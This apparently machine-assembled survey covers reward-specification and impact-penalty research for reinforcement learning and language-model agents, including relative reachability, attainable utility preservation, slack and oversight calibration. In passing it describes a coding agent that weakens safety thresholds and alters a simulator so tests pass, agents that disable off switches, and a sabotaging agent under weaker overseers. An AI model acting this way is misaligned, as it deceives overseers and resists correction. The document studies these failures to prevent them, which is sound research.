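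Suppose a task has several rewards, and let J₁, J₂ and so on be a policy's expected totals for them. Their Theorem 1 states that if a single Markovian reward can express a ranking based on these totals, a weighted sum of the original rewards can express it too. To calculate a policy's expected total for any reward, you multiply the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy earns it, then add up the results. The total is therefore linear in those frequencies, and a linear function that depends only on J₁, J₂ and so on must be a weighted sum of them.

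A weighted sum of length and tone can't express "as short as possible, with tone no worse than now". If the current text has 80% expert tone, the shortest version with at least 80% wins, so 150 words at 80% beats 200 words at 90%. A point of tone must therefore be worth less than five words. Below 80%, tone comes first, so 300 words at 80% beats 100 words at 70%, and a point of tone must be worth more than 20 words. No weights satisfy both conditions. Skalse and Abate show that constraints like this one can't be reduced to a single reward unless the threshold makes no difference or the two rewards rank policies identically. Priority lists can't be reduced to a single reward either, for a similar reason.

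An agent that maximises an expected total prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model caution with a curved utility function, under which each extra unit counts for less. In Theorem 2, Skalse and Abate prove that a developer can't obtain such a curve by rewriting the reward. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all possible histories the same way, their totals differ only by a constant and a scaling factor, which rules out a curve. A cautious agent would have to know how much it had already gained or lost before deciding whether to gamble, and a reward for a single step doesn't include that information. The developer may still be able to build a suitable reward for one particular environment, but it could fail in another.

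These limits apply to a single reward. Reinforcement learning can still handle many of the tasks, because existing algorithms for constraints and priority lists keep the rewards separate during training.

### Tasks about what remains possible

Some requests concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these *modal tasks* and give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state".

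A modal reward R(s, a, τ) depends on the situation s and the action a, as an ordinary reward does, and also on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action.

"Do not make impossible what was possible before" is a modal task too. It penalises an action if the agent can no longer reach some situation that it could reach before. Which situations the agent can reach depends on τ. For example, two buildings might differ only in one door, which a robot closes behind it while carrying a box. In the first building the door opens from both sides, and in the second it locks. The robot's situation and action are the same in both, so an ordinary reward gives both the same score, but the instruction requires a penalty only in the second.

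Theorem 3 in Skalse and Abate's paper covers such cases. An ordinary reward can reproduce the modal reward in any one environment, but no single ordinary reward can do so in all environments unless the modal reward's dependence on τ makes no real difference. A developer who knew about the door could add a penalty for closing it, but would have to identify every such problem in advance.

Taken literally, the instruction also forbids the robot from using up paper to print a document someone asked for. Like the list of things to keep, the instruction needs an exemption for whatever the target change requires.

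Skalse and Abate sketch a way to train on modal tasks, though they don't test it. While learning its main task, the agent also learns how well it could carry out a second one, such as returning to the start. The method then multiplies the main reward by a number that falls to zero when returning is impossible. Several impact penalties, including those for lost reachability, are also modal.

The distinction also matters to the assistant's developer. Overwriting the old version and archiving it produce the same answers today, but only archiving lets the developer restore it later.

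### More expressive objectives

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for writing an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. It considers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone.

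Of the other 16 formalisms, 14 can express everything that Markovian rewards can, and more. They include:

- *Reward machines*, which add a small memory, so that the reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier.
- *Regularised reinforcement learning*, which adds a term that depends on the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions.
- *Outer nonlinear rewards*, which apply a function to the expected total. The function can be a threshold, so that reaching 50% is enough and 90% is no better.
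- *Outer multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which applies a function to several expected totals at once. "As short as possible, with tone no worse than now" fits here.

The two exceptions are linear temporal logic, under which each history either passes or fails, and average reward over unlimited time, which isn't affected by anything that happens only at the beginning. Each can express some rankings that Markovian rewards can't, and vice versa.

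A direct ranking of all policies is the most expressive option, because by definition it can express any preference among them. Some priority lists need such a ranking because no assignment of numbers to policies reproduces their order.

Subramani and colleagues' test can't detect the advantage of modal rewards, which is that one instruction works in every environment. The test lets the developer choose a new objective for each environment, and a Markovian reward is enough in any single environment. Modal rewards would therefore count as no more expressive than Markovian ones.

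More expressive objectives tend to be harder to optimise because they lack the structure that common algorithms rely on. With Markovian rewards, the value of a situation is the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so an algorithm can improve one decision at a time. If the objective applies a threshold to the expected total, the value of a decision depends on how the policy performs everywhere else. A threshold also gives no credit for progress below it, so if the threshold is 50%, a policy that improves from 20% to 30% gets the same score as before. With a direct ranking of policies, the only option may be to compare them one by one.

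Expressive formalisms can also require an impractical amount of specification. To be fully expressive, outer multi-objective learning needs a separate reward for every combination of situation, action and next situation. With 100 situations and ten actions, it needs 100,000 rewards. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable in general, but they didn't study the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. Skalse and Abate point out, however, that if the function applied to the totals is smooth, an algorithm can follow its slope. They give smooth versions of several objectives, including one that counts how many rewards reach their thresholds. They expect a constraint such as "tone no worse than now" to have a smooth version if the developer knows how low the constrained score can go, but they aren't sure it has one otherwise.

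### Doing the task first, within an allowance

A developer can also avoid weights by ranking the objectives. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, first find the best expected reward for the task. They then let the agent give up a limited amount of that reward, called the *slack*, to reduce side effects. They use this design partly because the two objectives often have different units, such as minutes spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug.

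Suppose the shortest route for the box takes 20 steps and crosses a rug, while a route around the rug takes 22. A slack of two steps lets the robot avoid the rug. If the route around takes 30 steps, the 10 extra steps exceed the slack, and the robot dirties the rug.

For the assistant, suppose the developer has three candidates and the task is to shorten the answers:

| Allowance | Versions that qualify | Version chosen |
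|---|---|---|
| 0 words | (150, 70, 60, 2) | (150, 70, 60, 2) |
| 20 words | The above and (165, 78, 60, 2) | (165, 78, 60, 2) |
| 50 words | The above and (200, 80, 60, 2) | (200, 80, 60, 2) |

Users may find "up to 20 extra words" easier to judge than a weight on tone. But the allowance still fixes a trade-off between tone and length on their behalf, and the method will use all of it for even a tiny gain in tone. If the second candidate's tone were 70.1%, the developer would still accept 15 extra words for it.

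When side effects are avoidable, software can calculate the smallest sufficient slack. It solves the task once normally and once with every harmful action disabled, and takes the difference between the two expected rewards. For the first rug, the difference is two steps. If the task is impossible with those actions disabled, no finite slack is enough to avoid the side effects, so somebody has to choose how much slack to allow. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% of the expected task cost in that case, because their avoidable cases typically needed no more than that.

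During planning, the slack becomes a limit on each decision. An action qualifies if its expected task reward is within (1 − γ) × slack of the best action's. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 2, each decision may lose at most 0.1. Even if every decision loses that much, the discounted losses can't add up to more than 2. However, the rule rejects a detour that loses 2 in a single decision, even though the total loss is within the slack. To allow it, the developer would have to raise the slack to 40, which would also raise the limit on total discounted loss to 40.

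In simulated box-pushing and driving on 15-by-15 grids, the ordered method greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries about randomly chosen actions. An agent that subtracted a weighted penalty from its task reward did poorly with a penalty model learned from the same kind of queries. With a perfect model, it did much better, sometimes almost as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. Ordering the objectives may therefore help mainly when the learned penalties contain errors.

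The order also determines what is protected. When the task comes first, nothing limits the side effects, so the method will pick a version that ruins disclosure if every version within the allowance does. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend this method for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. For a nurse who relies on drug warnings, the developer should reverse the order by first requiring disclosure to stay at its present level and then shortening the answers as far as that allows.

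### Whether a fixed objective ends badly

In all of these methods, somebody writes down the objective before the agent acts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a fixed objective that scores only outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass.

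They define catastrophe by comparing two ignorant agents. The first acts at random, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second is highly capable but maximises a random objective, and may change the world beyond recognition. An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between theirs.

Their Theorem 1 gives the least information about the designer's true preferences that an objective must contain to stay above the threshold:

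information ≥ (1/p) × D

Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it measures how far the safety threshold is above the value from maximising a random objective. If p is tiny, the objective has to cover a huge number of possible outcomes, because the designer can't know which good ones will be achievable.

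The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective in advance, and it contains no information about the environment beyond what the true preferences imply.
- The objective depends only on outcomes.
- The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other.
- The value of outcomes is also independent of which ones the agent can bring about.
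- The agent knows its environment and maximises the objective fully.

How much information this requires depends heavily on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, a random objective yields about 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, then multiplying by millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a complete description of one would be.

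Whether a "keep the rest" clause meets the conditions depends on how the developer writes it. A list of target values, such as 80% expert tone and 2% refusals, meets the conditions on the objective because it is a fixed objective about outcomes, but it doesn't protect attributes that aren't on the list.

"Keep everything else as it was at the start" can also meet those conditions, because an outcome here is a whole history, which can include the start. The doubtful condition is that values are independent. People have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so a state that closely resembles the present one is more likely to be acceptable than a random one. This kind of evidence is the main reason to include the clause, but the theorem rules it out.

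Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 2 relaxes the condition by grouping outcomes of equal value into clusters, and p becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that p could stay just as small, assuming that all outcomes in a cluster are attainable in the same environments. That assumption looks wrong for a cluster like "the world stays much as it is". Its members differ in many details, but an agent can nearly always reach one of them by doing very little. With p close to 1, the bound in the example above falls from four million bits to about four.

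A third wording is "keep everything else as it would have been if the agent had done nothing". What would have happened depends on the actual environment, so this wording isn't a fixed function of the outcome and the theorem doesn't cover it. An agent given only this clause could satisfy it by doing nothing, which isn't catastrophic by Marklund and colleagues' definition. When the clause is combined with a task, the protection it gives depends on how the designer measures and weights the difference from the do-nothing outcome.

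The theorem also doesn't cover many rewards for an assistant, because they score the agent's action directly, using features like an answer's length and tone, rather than an outcome such as whether users come back the next week.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent can make a poor objective useful. Their limited agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

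λ × (expected score) − D(P, P₀)

where P₀ is a default distribution that uses no information about the environment or the true preferences, and D(P, P₀) is the divergence between the two. If some of the default policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, there is an objective and a value of λ for which the agent does better than the default. The theorem doesn't tell a designer how to find that value, and too large a λ brings back the original danger.

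## Penalising changes the user did not ask for

Marklund and colleagues' limited agent loses score when it departs from a default way of acting. An impact penalty similarly lowers an agent's score when the agent changes the world.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

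Here s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is a weight. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the baseline, the measure and the weight as three separate choices.

Penalising irreversible actions is more flexible than banning them. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban would rule out the omelette however much somebody wanted it. With a penalty, the reward for making the omelette can be larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs, while saving a second or two by walking through a vase isn't worth the penalty for breaking it.

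### Measuring the change

One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is at most 1. If γ is below 1, distant states count as less reachable. If γ is exactly 1, R is just the probability of ever getting there. The measure is then 1 − R(s; s′). Its flaw is that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so a robot pays the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

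*Relative reachability* compares access to every state, not just the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state x in S, the sum adds how much less reachable x is from s than from s′, ignoring any gain.

Suppose a room has three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight states if we ignore where the robot is. With γ = 1 and all three vases intact in the baseline, the robot could reach all eight. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. Each vase adds only half as much as the one before, so in a room with a hundred vases, a robot that had already broken ten could break the other ninety with almost no further penalty.

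Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. In their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things the agent might have been asked to do. Q_i(s, a) is the total the agent could earn on auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

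- PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|
- SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)
- AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward, λ is the weight (called β above), and both sums run over the auxiliary rewards. Dividing by SCALE turns the change into a share of what the agent could have earned after doing nothing.

Take a robot with two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and standing by the window, and treat each route across the room as a single action:

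| Action | Could earn on flowers | Could earn on window | Scaled penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the vase | 8 | 11 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 12 | 8/20 = 0.4 | 1.0 |

The auxiliary goals don't have to include anything the user wants. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins many arbitrary goals has probably ruined some that matter. In their tests, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough.

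Both measures depend on what the agent could do next, which makes these penalties modal tasks in Skalse and Abate's sense. Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains. Counting gains matters if, for example, somebody is about to switch the agent off. By disabling the switch, the agent can get more reward on every auxiliary goal than if it had done nothing, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that. But penalising gains can also discourage improvements people want, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

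### Choosing the weight

In the table above, going round the vase scores 0.9 − 0.05λ, breaking it scores 1.0 − 0.4λ, and doing nothing scores 0. Going round scores higher than breaking the vase once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 0.29. Above 18, the penalty for going round exceeds its reward, so the robot does nothing.

That range is wide because the measure penalises breaking the vase eight times as much as going round it. If the careful route's penalty were 0.35, only weights between 2 and about 2.57 would work, and at 0.36 no weight would make the careful route the best choice.

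Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the weight can take the agent straight from inaction to harm. If the careful route has a penalty of 0.35, a designer who starts with a weight of 12 and keeps halving it will see the robot do nothing at 3 and break the vase at 1.5.

The right penalty weight can also change as agents improve. *PROVE* (2026) studies language-model agents that should see evidence before they accept work. With a reward for success and a penalty for accepting incorrect work, the weight had to exceed about 11 for waiting for evidence to be the better strategy. The required weight grows without limit as the agents become more competent, because unchecked work is then nearly always correct and the penalty seldom applies.

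### Choosing the baseline

The *starting state* is the simplest baseline, and it works if nothing but the agent changes the environment. Otherwise it leads to enforced stasis, where the agent prevents changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with a different goal still has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

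The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the good its task was meant to do. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

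The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Rescuing the vase then incurs one penalty, which the agent can't recover by putting the vase back. However, this baseline doesn't penalise delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step.

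The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates the agent doing nothing after its latest action, simulates it doing nothing instead of that action, and compares the two futures. This handles the falling vase but not every case. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

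All three failures could affect the assistant that a developer wants to give shorter answers:

| Baseline | What the penalty compares answers with | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The old assistant's answers on launch day | When the recommended dose of a drug changes, the penalty discourages updating the answer |
| Inaction | The conversation as it would have gone with the old assistant | The new assistant earns its reward for a short answer, then sends the missing half in its next message |
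| Stepwise inaction | The conversation if the old assistant took over from this point | Having left out a warning, the new assistant may gain nothing by adding it later, because the old one wouldn't have brought it up either |

Closing the door is also offsetting, but in that case people want it. To tell the cases apart, Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent should undo the open door, which is only a means to the shopping, but leave the vase safe, because its safety is a consequence of the task. Given a causal graph of the environment, a designer could protect everything that follows from reaching the goal and let the agent undo its other effects. So far this works only for tasks with a distinct goal.

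Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend the inaction baseline because it gives the agent a reason to close the door. Lindner and colleagues discuss a related proposal to prevent bad offsetting by continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task remains done. They object that a reward large enough to do this might also outweigh harmful side effects, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to avoid being switched off.

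Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a sequence of actions and compares the whole sequence with doing nothing. The agent would then close a door it had just opened, but wouldn't try to reverse something it did years ago that other people may now rely on.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering at any point, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline doesn't penalise this agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The designer has to supply a better default action, such as following the road, and it's hard to define one that works for every task.

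Chaotic environments also pose a problem, because almost any action eventually changes the weather. The better an agent predicts, the more of these effects it sees, and the more reason it has to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues relay Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, so that random disturbances largely average out. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

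Designers of software agents can avoid some of this by deciding in advance which parts of the world count. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares each action with doing nothing, but only on designated items such as ledgers, databases and messages to other people. Generating text doesn't count, and neither do changes the agent can freely and immediately reverse. However, designers then have to write the kind of list that impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

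### What the early experiments found

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments used the sushi belt, the vase belt and a room with a box in the way. In the box room, the agent's shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, but a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The results are averaged over 20 runs, on a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the best.

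In the box room, the agent without a penalty scored 0. Penalising unreachability didn't help, because neither route lets the agent restore the starting state exactly, so both routes incur the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and the attainable utility measure both scored close to 1.

In the two belt worlds, an agent without a penalty did well, scoring 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. A badly designed penalty caused the problem it was meant to prevent. An agent penalised with relative reachability scored 0 with the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, and 0 with the vase when the baseline was inaction and γ was below 1. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, both measures did well in all three worlds.

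For every combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score the agent never saw, which included whether the agent had behaved safely. A real-world designer doesn't have such a score, so the results show how well each penalty works once somebody has found a good weight.

Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time in five gridworlds. Depending on the gridworld, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet that was moving towards a person. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards and a penalty weight of 0.67.

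| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, counting losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
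| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and it failed the two tests you would expect it to fail as a result. Turner and colleagues think it would pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the table is mostly evidence about those two choices rather than about whether goals or states make the better measure. A version of AUP that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test because it couldn't simulate the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

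In these worlds, the agent never finished if the penalty weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled SCALE, which left a net reward of 1 − λ.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which levels are random and a small disturbance can spread. Learning many random auxiliary rewards would have taken far too much experience, so the agent used a single one, which a neural network derived from random exploration. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AUP significantly reduced side effects while the agent stayed competitive at its main task. One variant worked well on one task but reduced side effects only slightly on the others. The thesis also notes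 that calling AUP "conservative" is an informal judgment.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Two projects from 2026 penalise language-model agents for particular harms instead of for change in general. *RLVP* (2026) penalises destructive actions that software can check for, which cut those actions to about a sixth of their level under training on outcomes alone. The agent also issued more productive commands, so it hadn't simply become passive.

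*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gave agents the chance to do each other favours, some of which could damage the work of a team that wasn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the harm rate among these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tackle the weight. They keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between the scores it receives and the scores of a safe default action. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

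new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. A harmful action raises the weight, and a harmless one lowers it slightly.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up no higher than α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof relies on a weight above which the agent always takes the default action. This weight is the largest ratio of any action's advantage over the default to its penalty. For the vase, the ratios are 0.9/0.05 and 1.0/0.4, and the larger is the 18 found earlier. The default is assumed to cause no loss, so a high enough weight always stops the harm.

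In the vase example, a user might not expect that with a target rate of 0.05, the robot never stops breaking vases. Suppose it makes the same trip every day with a new vase in the way, α is 0.05, η is 0.1, and the weight starts at 0. The robot breaks a vase on each of the first four trips, which raises the weight to 0.38. Each trip without a breakage then lowers it by 0.005. After 19 of these trips the weight is 0.285, just below the threshold, and the robot breaks another vase. From then on it breaks one vase every 20 trips, which matches the target rate, because the weight keeps falling until the next breakage. With a target of zero, the weight would never fall, and the robot would stop breaking vases after the third.

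Violation rates in the experiments came close to their targets. In one text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical acts in its games, an unconstrained agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5%. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The agent with the 15% target earned about as much in the game as the unconstrained one, while the agent with the 5% target earned about a quarter less.

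A harder test used 300 programming tasks. A strong agent, sometimes instructed to sabotage its work, attempted the tasks, and ten weaker models reviewed its solutions. Without oversight, 55% of the accepted solutions were sabotaged. With a target sabotage rate of 5%, the actual rate was 5.0%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 29% to 14.3%. Always accepting the agent's most minimal attempt, which was never sabotaged, solved 12% of tasks.

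Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the system has to observe the losses, that a safe default isn't always easy to find, and that controlling an average is a poor way to prevent rare catastrophes. Someone also has to define the loss. A developer could use the method to keep the share of answers missing a drug warning below 1%, but only after deciding that drug warnings matter.

### Preserving future tasks

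The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason to care about side effects, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks:

extra reward = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and V_i(s) is how well the agent could do that task starting from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the task is assumed to have a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. In the paper, each future task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target.

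By itself, this reward encourages the agent to prevent changes, such as the customer eating the sushi, since a future task might involve it. The paper solves this by imagining a second agent that has done nothing since the start. In environments without randomness, the first agent gets credit for a future task only up to what the second could achieve. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, keeping it earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, it could earn more than it would by following the default. They prove that the modified reward creates no such incentive in environments without randomness. In those environments it also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so the paper's main contribution is a justification for that measure.

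In their gridworlds, an agent whose only extra reward was for being able to return to the starting state avoided the vase but pushed the box into the corner. It also pushed both boxes into corners in a puzzle where it had to collect coins. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost its extra reward by doing so and then had no reason to avoid other irreversible changes. The future-task agent caused no side effects in any of these worlds. The exact method ran out of memory on a larger puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could run on it but misplaced about one box per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

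### Counting effects on other agents

The measures so far protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about both AUP and the future-task method. For example, an agent that pockets the only key to a workshop locks everybody else out, but it loses almost none of its own options because it can still use or return the key whenever it likes.

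Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add the expected rewards of other agents to the acting agent's reward, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In one experiment, two agents each have to make a box in a factory with a single key. The results depend on the coefficient:

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
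|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90. The first agent loses 8 points by waiting and saves the second agent 8, so waiting requires a coefficient of 1.

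An agent that cares a lot about another agent can inconvenience third parties. In one example, an agent hates people walking through its garden. If the acting agent has a caring coefficient of 10 for that agent, it spends 50 points on a fence. A user who asked for one change would not have expected the fence, which also forces a third agent to take a longer route.

A more restrained version counts others' losses relative to the starting state but gives no credit for their gains. When several agents want to play with a doll, the acting agent leaves it where it is, because moving it would make one of them worse off. This version is closest to "keep everything else", though the agent might still harm somebody if it could make up for the harm elsewhere. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how to learn what other agents want and how to compare agents' rewards when they are on different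 scales.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' slack method puts the task first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* goes further and puts the constraint on harm to others before the agent's own objective.

### Forbidding a change only as a means

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing an agent's incentive to change *delicate* parts of the world, rather than penalising the change. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are an example. A designer may not want to specify which beliefs a recommendation system should encourage, but can still make sure that the system gains nothing by changing them.

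To do this, the designer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. If the agent first pushes the person into the river, the short path earns 10. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

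The method blocks only one route from action to reward. It would stop a robot from knocking over a vase to clear its path, but not from accidentally brushing one off a shelf, because that breakage doesn't help the robot reach its goal. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it.

The second experiment tests the method without stability. A simulated recommendation system earns reward when users click, and users become more interested in whatever it shows them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It couldn't stop the drift, because accurate recommendations show people more of what they already like, and even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. The method also needs a simulation or strong assumptions, because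 experiments alone generally can't separate the effects that run through the delicate part from the rest.

Suppose a developer rewards the assistant for using fewer words per conversation. The assistant could score well by being so curt that users stop asking follow-up questions. A path-specific objective would remove this incentive by counting words as if users were as willing to ask as they were with the old assistant. But users may still be put off if short answers sound curt, and the objective would not penalise that.

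### Penalties and preference statements

Unlike preference statements, an impact penalty gives every version of the assistant a score, so any two can be compared. Suppose the developer gives a version 1 point for halving the length of its answers, then subtracts a penalty multiplied by a weight λ. The penalty is the total change in the other three attributes, in percentage points, divided by 100. The present assistant scores 0. The short, less expert version, (150, 70, 60, 2), scores 1 − 0.1λ, so it wins if λ is below 10. The developer's choice of weight therefore decides the ranking of a pair that the users' statements left unranked.

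The choice of measure also determines other trade-offs. A version that sounds more expert, (150, 90, 60, 2), gets the same score as the one that sounds less expert. So does (150, 80, 60, 12), which refuses six times as many requests as the present assistant. Counting only losses would distinguish the more expert-sounding version from the less expert-sounding one, but users disagree about whether more refusals or fewer would be a loss.

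Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller can score higher by choosing a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty in the objective does not correct this, because a kilogram of either adds the same penalty. The penalty would also discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so did not reduce production.

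The reason to leave things alone is again that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Lindner and colleagues therefore accept the penalty as a rough approximation to what people want. The approximation is least reliable where people are unhappy with how things are, which is often why they want an agent.

The penalty's other advantage, that it needs no list of attributes, is only partly real. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI system works out that its actions will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that any useful measure has to reflect what people care about.

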